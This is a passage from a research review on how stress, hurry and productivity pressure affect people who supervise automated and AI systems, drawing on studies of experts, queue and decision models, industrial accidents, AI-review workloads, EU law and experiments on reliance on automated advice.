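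Recognising a pattern takes little working memory, so it ought to hold up fairly well under stress. Imagining how the plan will unfold takes more, because the commander has to keep the building, the crew and the fire in mind while updating the picture step by step. An expert under stress could therefore still have a good first idea but be less able to find the flaw in it. Klein's interviews can't show whether this happens, because nobody measured the commanders' stress, and people who describe a decision long afterwards may leave out alternatives they briefly considered. The interviews are also weaker evidence about the quality of experienced people's decisions than about how they make them.

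### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two of them tried to establish where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. They agreed that a skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** The signs a person can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. Burning buildings are regular enough for this, but the prices of individual shares are not.
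- **A chance to learn the regularities.** The person needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted, because people can feel as sure of an intuition they haven't learned from experience as of one they have. Professionals are often expert at some parts of their job and not at others, without knowing which are which.

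Rare automation failures often meet the first condition, a regular environment, but not the second, enough practice to learn it. The physics of a refinery is the same every day, and a blocked outlet always makes a level rise if the flow in continues. But if a particular fault occurs once every four years at a console shared among five crews, each crew will face it about once in 20 years. When designers automate routine control, they also remove many of the small disturbances from which operators used to learn how the plant behaves, leaving them with plenty of practice at watching the system work.

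Feedback is also poor after a failure. A supervisor who shuts down a unit may never learn whether it would otherwise have exploded. An official who overrules software that flagged a benefit claim as fraudulent may not hear what became of the claim. Software also changes, so a supervisor who has learned how one version fails may have to start again after an update, in which case even the first condition is not met.

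Companies can provide some of the missing experience. A simulator can present a fault that occurs once in 20 years several times in an afternoon and show the result of each decision within minutes. Reports of earlier incidents are a cheaper substitute, and one about the overfilled drum in 2019 could have helped the Toledo board operators. But these methods work only for faults that somebody has already seen or imagined. For other faults, even a very experienced supervisor's intuition is a guess that needs checking.

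### What paramedics lose under stress

Paramedics follow drilled procedures but also have to judge changing situations, so studies of their work can compare the two skills more directly than most laboratory tests can. In a 2012 study by LeBlanc and colleagues, 22 paramedics treated simulated patients in a low-stress and a high-stress scenario. Assessors scored specific actions on a checklist and rated each performance overall. According to *From 911 to Hospital*, the well-rehearsed checklist actions held up under high stress, but the paramedics' overall ratings, communication and later recall of the case were worse.

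In a related 2005 study, LeBlanc and other colleagues found that paramedics calculated drug doses less accurately after a stressful simulated call than in a quiet classroom. Working out a dose takes analysis, because the paramedic has to hold the patient's weight, a concentration and a rate in mind and combine them. A stressed paramedic can therefore attach the monitor and open the airway as usual but still get the dose wrong.

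These experiments are consistent with the premise that stress impairs analysis more than practised responses, but they don't prove it. A checklist records whether a paramedic did something, but may not show that they did it late or clumsily. An overall rating reflects everything the assessor noticed, so it may detect small losses that a checklist can't. With only 22 people, a modest loss in the rehearsed steps could also have gone undetected.

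The decline in communication matters to supervisors because they often depend on people they can't see. If a board operator tells an outside crew to drain a drum, but not where the liquid might be coming from, the crew can't question the plan. Poor recall matters at a shift handover because the incoming supervisor relies on the outgoing supervisor's account.

### Practised skills that fail, and training to protect them

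Other research suggests that stress can impair practised skills. Beilock and Carr (2001), in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance*, had people practise golf putting for a long time and then offered them money to putt well. People who had practised in ordinary conditions putted worse under this pressure, probably because they began to pay attention to movements that normally don't need it. People who had practised in front of a video camera did not get worse, perhaps because they were used to thinking about themselves as they putted.

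Threat, like money, can impair a practised skill. In *Training with Anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) found that Dutch police officers shot less accurately at an opponent who fired coloured soap cartridges at them than at a target that could not shoot back. One group then practised against such opponents, and another practised on cardboard targets. Afterwards, the first group shot as well under threat as without it, and still did four months later. The second group still shot less accurately under threat. Both groups had practised shooting, so the difference came from practising while anxious.

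Stress exposure training applies this idea to whole jobs. Trainees first learn how stress is likely to affect them. They then practise the task along with coping techniques, such as controlling their breathing or deciding what to attend to first. Finally, they perform the task under stressors that the instructor gradually makes stronger. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies, with 1,837 participants, of a closely related method called stress inoculation training, and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. In *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* (2001), Driskell, Johnston and Salas found that people who had trained with one stressor or task kept some of the benefit when they faced a new one.

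That last result is encouraging for supervisors, because nobody can rehearse every fault. But the new tasks were simple laboratory exercises, very different from diagnosing an unfamiliar failure in a large plant. Training can't teach supervisors about faults that the instructors never thought of, but it may help most by making the emergency less frightening, which leaves more working memory for the problem.

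The premise that stress spares practised responses is therefore too strong. Drilled steps probably hold up better under stress than calculation, communication and overall judgement, especially if people have drilled them under realistic pressure. The evidence for this comes from a few small studies of emergency workers, not from the experiments on habit. A practised response also helps only if it suits the fault, and opening the normal drains at Toledo did not.

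## Time pressure and productivity pressure

Supervisors need time to check whether a practised response suits the fault. Sometimes the fault limits that time, as when a vessel is about to overflow. At other times the organisation does. Productivity pressure is pressure from targets, queues, staffing or managers to keep output up, even when caution would slow it. A supervisor under this pressure may feel no threat and reason well, but still make mistakes because they stop checking too soon.

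### How hurry differs from impaired thinking

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with evidence accumulation models. The traffic research review *Knowing When to Move* (2026) explains that in these models, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, and the person then decides.

Suppose a supervisor has to judge whether an alarm signals a real fault, and it does. The evidence starts at 0 and moves towards "fault" at an average rate *v*, while random noise of size 1 pushes it up and down. The supervisor concludes that there is a fault if the evidence reaches +*a*, and that there is none if it reaches −*a*. So *v* is how quickly the person extracts useful information, and *a* is how much evidence they want before deciding. Two formulas follow, in which exp and tanh are standard functions on a scientific calculator:

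chance of a correct choice = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*va*))

mean time to decide = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*va*)

| Supervisor | *v* | *a* | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and unhurried | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Weakened analysis | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Weakened analysis and hurried | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| Weakened analysis, with enough time to make up for it | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

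These values are illustrative, and the unit of time is arbitrary. The hurried supervisor and the one with weakened analysis make the same number of mistakes, but the second takes four times as long to decide. A supervisor with both problems is right only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A supervisor whose analysis has weakened by half needs four times as long as a calm one to get back to 88 per cent, and few emergencies or production targets allow that much time.

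Experimenters can change the boundary and the rate separately. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains that telling people to be fast or accurate moves the boundary, while making the signal harder to pick out changes the rate.

### Fitting the model to people under stress

Acute stress would lower *a* if it worked like time pressure. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) suggests that time limits may lower *a*. The review treats time pressure and stress separately, though it notes that one can cause the other.

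Experiments on stress itself have not shown a clear drop in *a*. Calderan and colleagues found that stressed people had a lower *v* but not a lower *a*, like the supervisor with weakened analysis. The knapsack experiment also suggests no clear drop in *a*, since people with higher cortisol ran out of time more often.

By contrast, in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021) found that people under threat needed less evidence to conclude something they didn't want to be true. They told one group that they would give a filmed speech to a panel at the end of the session, and another that they would write a short essay. Everyone then watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, and judged which of the two the factory mostly made. One kind of factory won them points and the other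 lost them points, whatever they answered.

The analysis covered 83 people. Those who expected only an essay took in evidence faster in the factory that won them points, and identified it correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the other factory. The threatened people showed no such preference for good news and identified the two factories about equally well (76 and 77 per cent). Their overall accuracy was no worse, and they looked at as much evidence as the others. Their boundary was slightly but not significantly lower.

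The threat therefore made people more willing to believe bad news without making them hasty or worse at the task. A supervisor who feels threatened might also accept more quickly that there is a fault. But the factory game involved no danger, and the speech was unrelated to the game.

Milder stress seems to have less effect. In *Mild acute stress improves response speed without impairing accuracy or interference control* (Shields, Rivers and colleagues, 2019), 50 students took the cold-water test in small groups that were free to chat, and 57 others took its lukewarm version. The students then reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows beside it. The cold-water group answered faster and just as accurately. In the study's model, the gain came from quicker movement once the students had decided, so the decisions were no hastier.

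*The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* found that a threat did not change how fast people recognised aggressive behaviour, although it shifted the starting point from which evidence accumulated for some facial expressions. In *Diffusion Modelling Reveals the Decision Making Processes Underlying Negative Judgement Bias*, rats given a drug that causes anxiety became more cautious, and at the higher dose they also took in evidence more slowly. None of the human experiments involved diagnosing a complicated fault, so they are weak evidence about control rooms. Still, these findings are a reason not to assume that stress makes supervisors hasty.

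### How pressure to produce reaches a supervisor

A queue can hurry a supervisor without anyone giving an order. Suppose that software flags benefit claims and one official reviews them in turn. Claims arrive at random. Reviews take 90 seconds on average but vary widely (they are exponentially distributed, so most are short and a few are very long). The official can therefore finish 40 an hour. In the long run:

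average time from arrival to decision, in hours = 1 ÷ (cases the official can finish per hour − cases arriving per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Average review | Share of the time the official is busy | Average time per case, including waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 seconds | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 38 | 90 seconds | 95% | 30 minutes |
| 38 | 75 seconds | 79% | 6 minutes |

When arrivals rise by about a quarter, the average delay per case rises fivefold, to 30 minutes. At 38 cases an hour, the official has almost no slack to catch up after a busy spell or a difficult claim. The 30 minutes is a long-run average, and a shift that began with an empty queue would take many hours to approach it. But the official can see the list growing and knows that cutting each review by 15 seconds would bring the delay back to 6 minutes.

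By the first model's rough estimate, cutting review time by a sixth lowers accuracy from 88 per cent to about 86 if the whole review is spent weighing evidence. At 38 cases an hour, even this small drop means about one more wrong decision every hour. A manager can see the shorter queue on screen at once, but may not learn of a wrong decision for months, if ever.

A quota can have the same effect even when there is no queue. An official who has to finish 48 cases an hour has 75 seconds for each, and can spend longer on a hard one only by rushing the others. Thin staffing leaves no one to cover an absence. If two officials share 60 cases an hour and one goes home ill, the other can finish only 40, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour until someone helps or the reviews get shorter.

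Blame for needless stops affects decisions differently. A supervisor whose manager criticised the last false alarm may start each new case already leaning towards "nothing is wrong". Suppose that, in the model with *v* and *a* both at 1, the evidence starts at −0.5, halfway to the "no fault" boundary. The supervisor then stops the system needlessly in 3 per cent of harmless cases, down from 12, but misses 36 per cent of real faults, up from 12. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common real faults are and how much damage they do, which the supervisor may never have weighed.

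This bias is the opposite of the one Globig and colleagues found. A supervisor may be quicker to believe in a fault if they fear an explosion and slower if they fear a reprimand. In a real emergency the same person can have both fears, and no experiment shows which would affect their judgment more.

### Efficiency, thoroughness and drift

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel generalised the conflict between speed and care as the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People never have enough time and information to be completely thorough, so they take shortcuts based on informal rules such as "it looks fine" or "someone else will check it later". Hollnagel stresses that these shortcuts usually work and that organisations depend on them. After an accident, investigators call a shortcut negligence, although it counted as getting the job done when nothing went wrong.

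The principle helps explain why a sensible person skipped a check, but it is hard to test as a theory because almost any accident can be attributed to too little thoroughness and almost any delay to too much. To test it, researchers would have to predict which checks people will drop as the load rises.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen described how such economies add up over time. He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier methods. Both tend to move it towards the third. People know roughly where the first two boundaries are from the accounts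 and from how tired they feel, but they may not discover the third until they cross it.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut unless somebody reported otherwise, a practice that saved a little time on every crossing and had worked before. The official inquiry, under Mr Justice Sheen, quoted a company memo that urged officers to get ships out of Zeebrugge 15 minutes early. Managers had also dismissed captains' requests for indicator lights that would show whether the doors were closed.

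A weakness of the drift metaphor is that the path is much easier to trace after an accident than before. Inquiries seldom examine organisations that took similar shortcuts and never had an accident. Managers who want to use the idea need something they can measure while nothing is going wrong, such as how often people skip a check or how long they spend on one.

David Woods, an American researcher on how people cope with complex systems, calls a decision to give up production to reduce a risk a "sacrifice judgement". When someone stops production, others can see the lost output and late deliveries, but they usually can't see the accident that the stop prevented. At Toledo, shutting the crude unit down at noon would have reduced output, and no one could have proved afterwards that it had saved two lives. Woods concludes that an organisation has to support people who stop even when the stop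 turns out to have been unnecessary, because otherwise people will also make fewer of the stops that are necessary.

### Evidence from operating theatres, X-ray rooms and refineries

The best-known study of production pressure is *Production Pressure in the Work Environment* (Gaba, Howard and Jump, 1994), a survey of anaesthetists in California. Anaesthetists supervise machines that deliver gases and monitor the patient, and they can postpone an operation that seems too dangerous. Nearly half of those who replied had seen a colleague do something they considered unsafe because of pressure to keep the operating list moving. Thirty per cent reported strong or intense pressure from surgeons to go ahead with a case the anaesthetist wanted to cancel.

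Fewer than half of the anaesthetists replied, and those with a grievance may have been keener to reply. The survey also can't show whether any patient was harmed. It is still good evidence that the pressure exists and that colleagues apply it as well as managers.

In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read some abdominal scans at their normal pace and others about twice as fast. Major misses rose from 10 per cent of the scans to about 27 per cent at the faster pace. The experiment involved no threat to the radiologists, so the result is evidence about hurry. Five people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and doubling the pace is a much bigger change than trimming 15 seconds from a review.

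In process plants, most of the evidence comes from accidents. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while operators were restarting a unit. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's senior executives had weakened safety at the refinery. One board operator was running three units, after BP had merged jobs that more people used to do. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

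Texas City shows that productivity pressure can affect how many people are in the control room, and how tired they are, long before an emergency. The accident is poor evidence about acute stress, because the operators overfilled a tower for hours without realising it and so had little reason to feel threatened. Fatigue, workload and misleading instruments explain more of what they did than acute stress does.

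### Reviewing the output of AI systems at volume

When software produces more than people can check, queues form in kinds of work that didn't have them before. Overload, fatigue and acute stress should affect the people checking the output at different times. Overload should make their decisions worse whenever the queue is long, even at the start of a shift, while fatigue should make them worse as the hours pass, even when the queue is short. The effects of acute stress should appear after a threatening event, regardless of the hour or the length of the queue. Studies of AI review have mostly measured volume and delay, so they provide evidence about overload but not about acute stress.

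**Driverless cars.** On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the sudden rise in requests had created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

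That ratio can work as long as few cars need help at once. The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need help within minutes for the same reason. Average workload is therefore a bad guide to how many supervisors an organisation needs in an emergency. Waymo described delays but published no measurements of how the assistants felt or how accurate they were. Some may have been under acute stress, but the backlog would have formed even if they had all stayed calm.

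Programmers who use AI tools can write code faster than their colleagues can check it. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98 per cent more batches of changes, and review time rose by 91 per cent. Bugs per developer rose by 9 per cent. These are correlations, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in other ways.

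Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Productivity rose mainly among less experienced contributors. Core developers, who know a project best and are the hardest to replace, reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and produced 19 per cent less of their own. Neither this study nor the previous one measured stress, and both describe tools that are now more than a year old. Today's coding agents produce far more code per person.

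**Security alerts.** Analysts in security operations centres sort through alerts about possible intrusions, most of which turn out to be harmless. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to an AI model over ten months. They mostly asked it to explain a command or improve the wording of a report. Only about 4 per cent of questions asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. These analysts chose when to consult the model and made the decisions themselves. Their job is easier than approving a stream of machine verdicts, and the study doesn't measure how accurately people do that.

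Prolonged time pressure can also cause exhaustion. Neerincx and colleagues report that people under sustained time pressure may skip recovery and adopt ways of working that harm them over time. They recommend setting clear priorities, so that people know what they may leave undone. Such priorities could help an official with 38 claims an hour, because the manager would then share the decision to drop a check.

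### Tempo and the Minab school strike

AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war of 2026 raises the same question about tempo, with far higher stakes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people would have worked on the targets in parallel, and some of the work may have begun long before the strikes.

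On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. Accounts of the cause differ:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, as EconoTimes relates. Citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, it also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter that passed this on, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, has a headline that goes further than the officials did, since AI was one of several causes they named.
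- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as *Outlook India* reported in September 2026.
- David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was giving an opinion, and a human decision would not settle how much checking went into it.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, but that its Central Command had tightened targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

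No public finding shows that stress among the people supervising the system was a cause of the strike. Tempo and thin staffing are more plausible causes, given the officials' reported account, but they are also unproven. If the target data were years out of date, a calm analyst with an hour to spare might also have approved the strike, unless they had looked for a newer picture.

### What EU law asks of employers and deployers

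European law addresses some of these pressures through rules that apply to different people and take effect at different times. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps to decide on jobs, credit or public benefits. Under Article 14, which covers design, the people who oversee such a system should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

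Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (quoted on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The article also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources. Neither article mentions stress, quotas or a minimum time per case. A court could decide that "support" includes enough time, but the wording does not require that reading.

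In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the uneven division of responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. The provider has to enable the people overseeing a system to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer sets the pace of work. An official who understands automation bias but has 75 seconds per claim can do little with that knowledge.

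The ergonomics clause of the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230 (consolidated text, European Union, 2026), requires manufacturers to eliminate the operator's fatigue and "physical and psychological stress" or reduce them as far as possible. Its principles include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. But the clause covers the "intended conditions of use", which may not include an emergency, and it applies to machines, so it doesn't protect an official reviewing benefit claims.

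An older law, the EU's framework directive on health and safety at work (89/391), does cover that official. It requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with particular attention to monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. It is meant to protect workers' health, so an employer could comply and still have a review process that lets too many mistakes through.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The table shows the position in December 2026.

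| Rule | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 89/391, through national laws | Employers | Already in force |
| Machinery Regulation, ergonomics clause | Manufacturers | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in certain regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
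| AI safety requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | By 2 August 2028 |

Machinery has a separate row because the July regulation removed it from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Systems on the market before the AI Act's dates are generally exempt from its high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office could therefore lawfully run an older system for more than three years before Article 26 requires it to give its reviewers the necessary support.

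## Reliance on automated advice by stressed or hurried supervisors

An official with 75 seconds for a benefit claim can accept the software's verdict with one click or check it against the file. Checking takes time, and it takes working memory to hold the facts of the claim and compare them with the verdict. Supervisors will therefore probably rely on the software more when a queue leaves them little time or fear reduces their working memory.

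Reliance means acting on an automated aid's output. It is not always a mistake, but it can be too high or too low for the aid's accuracy. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* distinguishes misuse, which is accepting incorrect advice, from disuse, which is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias includes both misuse and missing a problem because the automation did not report it.

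Hurry makes people stop weighing evidence sooner, whereas stress seems to weaken the analysis itself, so the prediction needs a separate test for each.

### Two AI advisers and the Trier test

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) tested 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 75 of them on active military duty. Participants predicted whether the next number in a sequence would be 1, 2 or 3. They made a first choice, saw an AI adviser's choice and then gave a final answer. Two advisers alternated every ten trials. The researchers described both as about 90 per cent accurate, but one was right only 60 per cent of the time.

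After some practice, about half the participants took the Trier Social Stress Test and the rest took an easy version. Cortisol and anxiety rose only in the group that took the stress test. Everyone then did 100 trials and earned 40 cents for each correct answer, although only some knew about the money. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the adviser's choice.

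Participants relied more on the accurate adviser. Stressed participants said they trusted both advisers more, but stress had no significant overall effect on reliance. A supervisor's stated trust may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will follow automated advice.

The 63 men showed a different pattern. Among those who did not know about the payment, stressed men relied on the accurate adviser about 0.8 of a standard deviation less than unstressed men did, the opposite of the predicted effect. Stress made no such difference among men who knew about the payment. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that stress may have made unmotivated men worse at noticing how well the adviser was doing.

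That result is fragile. The comparison involved only 31 men and came from a subgroup analysis done after the combined data had shown no effect of stress. The 17 women were too few for a comparison. The pandemic had also cut recruitment short, leaving about 40 people in each stress group, so the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate overall effect.

The task also made good advice unusually valuable. Participants disagreed with the advisers on 56 per cent of trials, which suggests that their own first choices were right only about half the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to the advisers'. Following the accurate adviser was nearly always sensible, so the experiment is better evidence about whether stressed people use good advice than about whether they accept bad advice.

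Motivation had a stronger effect than stress. Participants who knew about the payment judged the accurate adviser's reliability more correctly, and those who were also stressed took longest when they rejected its advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake likewise took longer to make diagnoses with AI support. Supervisors in an emergency usually have strong reasons to get the answer right, which might keep them checking even when they are afraid, though the 40-cent payment was a much weaker incentive than theirs.

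Little other research tests the effect of stress directly. *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, a 2019 conference paper, only describes the plan for McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Impact of Induced Stress on Individual Performance, Team Coordination, and Human-AI Collaboration*, Singh (2024) had 32 people compete with automated agents to remove numbered blocks from a spreadsheet under increasing time pressure. People worked faster against fast agents and slower against slow ones. *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress*, a paper from the same research, also reports that participants focused narrowly on immediate concerns. Because the agents competed with participants rather than advising them, these results show only that a machine's pace can influence a person's. Almost no research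 has tested whether fear makes supervisors rely more on automated advice.

### Experiments on time pressure

The evidence on hurry is much better. Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Hurried people depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

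Time pressure can improve people's performance when they have a reliable automated aid. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid. In a follow-up experiment, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people could already find them without help.

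In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) asked sixteen people, mostly students, to match missiles to missions by hand or with software whose plans obeyed the main rules but were usually not the best available. Participants had five minutes in the easier scenario. In the hurried scenario, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds of using the software more often were about twice as high in the hurried scenario (interval 1.2 to 3.4), and performance was not significantly different. But the hurried scenario also required a second plan, so some participants might have used the software again even with time to spare.

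Some participants refused to use the software because they did not know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The simple prediction leaves out that a supervisor can be too overloaded to use an aid that would help. The best score in the hurried scenario came from someone who accepted the software's plan and then improved one part of it.

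Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a task much like checking passports. The 129 participants decided whether the two photographs in each of 78 pairs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then gave a first answer, saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and participants knew this.

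People changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second view and on 14.8 per cent after a 10-second view. The difference arose partly because their first answers were less accurate when they were hurried, so the system's advice differed from theirs more often. The advice raised their accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent on average, with the largest gain in the most hurried condition, but their accuracy remained well below the system's own 92 per cent at every viewing time.

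When the system was wrong, its advice made people's answers less accurate. Relative to their first answers, accuracy fell by 44 per cent after a 2-second view, 45 per cent after 5 seconds and 31 per cent after 10 seconds. The differences between these falls were not significant, but each person saw only two of the system's mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment can't rule out that hurry makes people accept more bad advice.

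People may search less thoroughly once they have an automated aid. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had participants search simulated medical images for target letters. Time pressure reduced accuracy when participants worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, so they were following its advice without checking thoroughly. Participants using the aid always did worse than the aid alone. In an earlier study, Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, and people using automation again mostly did worse than the automation alone.

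### Pathologists and military officers

Most of these participants were novices, but two recent studies tested professionals. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

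The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right the first time gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of the 25 per cent level that matters for a common DNA test. These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference is only suggestive. Some reversals may also have nothing to do with the AI, since experts can change their minds over two weeks without any advice.

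Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance left to the AI's estimate)

An expert who first said 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 per cent and settled on 30 per cent would score 0.5 for moving halfway to the AI's estimate. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. For this expert, the increase would mean moving about one percentage point further towards the AI's estimate, which is much too little to count as blind acceptance.

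In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels act as drone operators. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent of those that posed a moral dilemma. The paper reports no effect of either the AI or the time limit on these choices.

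Both the AI and the time limit affected how responsible people felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds. Salatino and colleagues link the effect of hurry to possible over-reliance, but they do not report how often participants followed the advice. Someone who had only 4 seconds might reasonably feel less responsible even for a decision made without the AI.

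Tatasciore and Loft report a more direct result in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), which Salatino and colleagues summarise. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They noticed fewer of the aid's mistakes when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. This should concern anyone who depends on hurried supervisors to catch errors, and it conflicts with the findings on face matching and pathology.

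### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in when people see the advice. In the luggage experiments with 4.5 or 9 seconds, people who saw the advice before the X-ray did worse under time pressure, just like people with no aid. When the advice came after the X-ray, only people without an aid did worse under time pressure. But forming an opinion first takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that under time pressure people responded faster when the advice came first, with similar accuracy. It also found that over-reliance on advice given afterwards rose marginally under time pressure. Showing the advice second therefore lets people form an independent opinion, but doesn't guarantee that they will stick to it when hurried.

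The aid's accuracy matters at least as much. In another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices used an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. It made their performance worse overall because it was no better than they were. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that an aid can be worse than none if its accuracy is below about 70 to 75 per cent. Accuracy also affects how people use advice. *Automated decision aids* fitted an evidence accumulation model to people's choices and found that they mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser, but counted a reliable aid's output directly as evidence. A reliable aid could therefore lead a hurried person to decide before collecting much evidence of their own.

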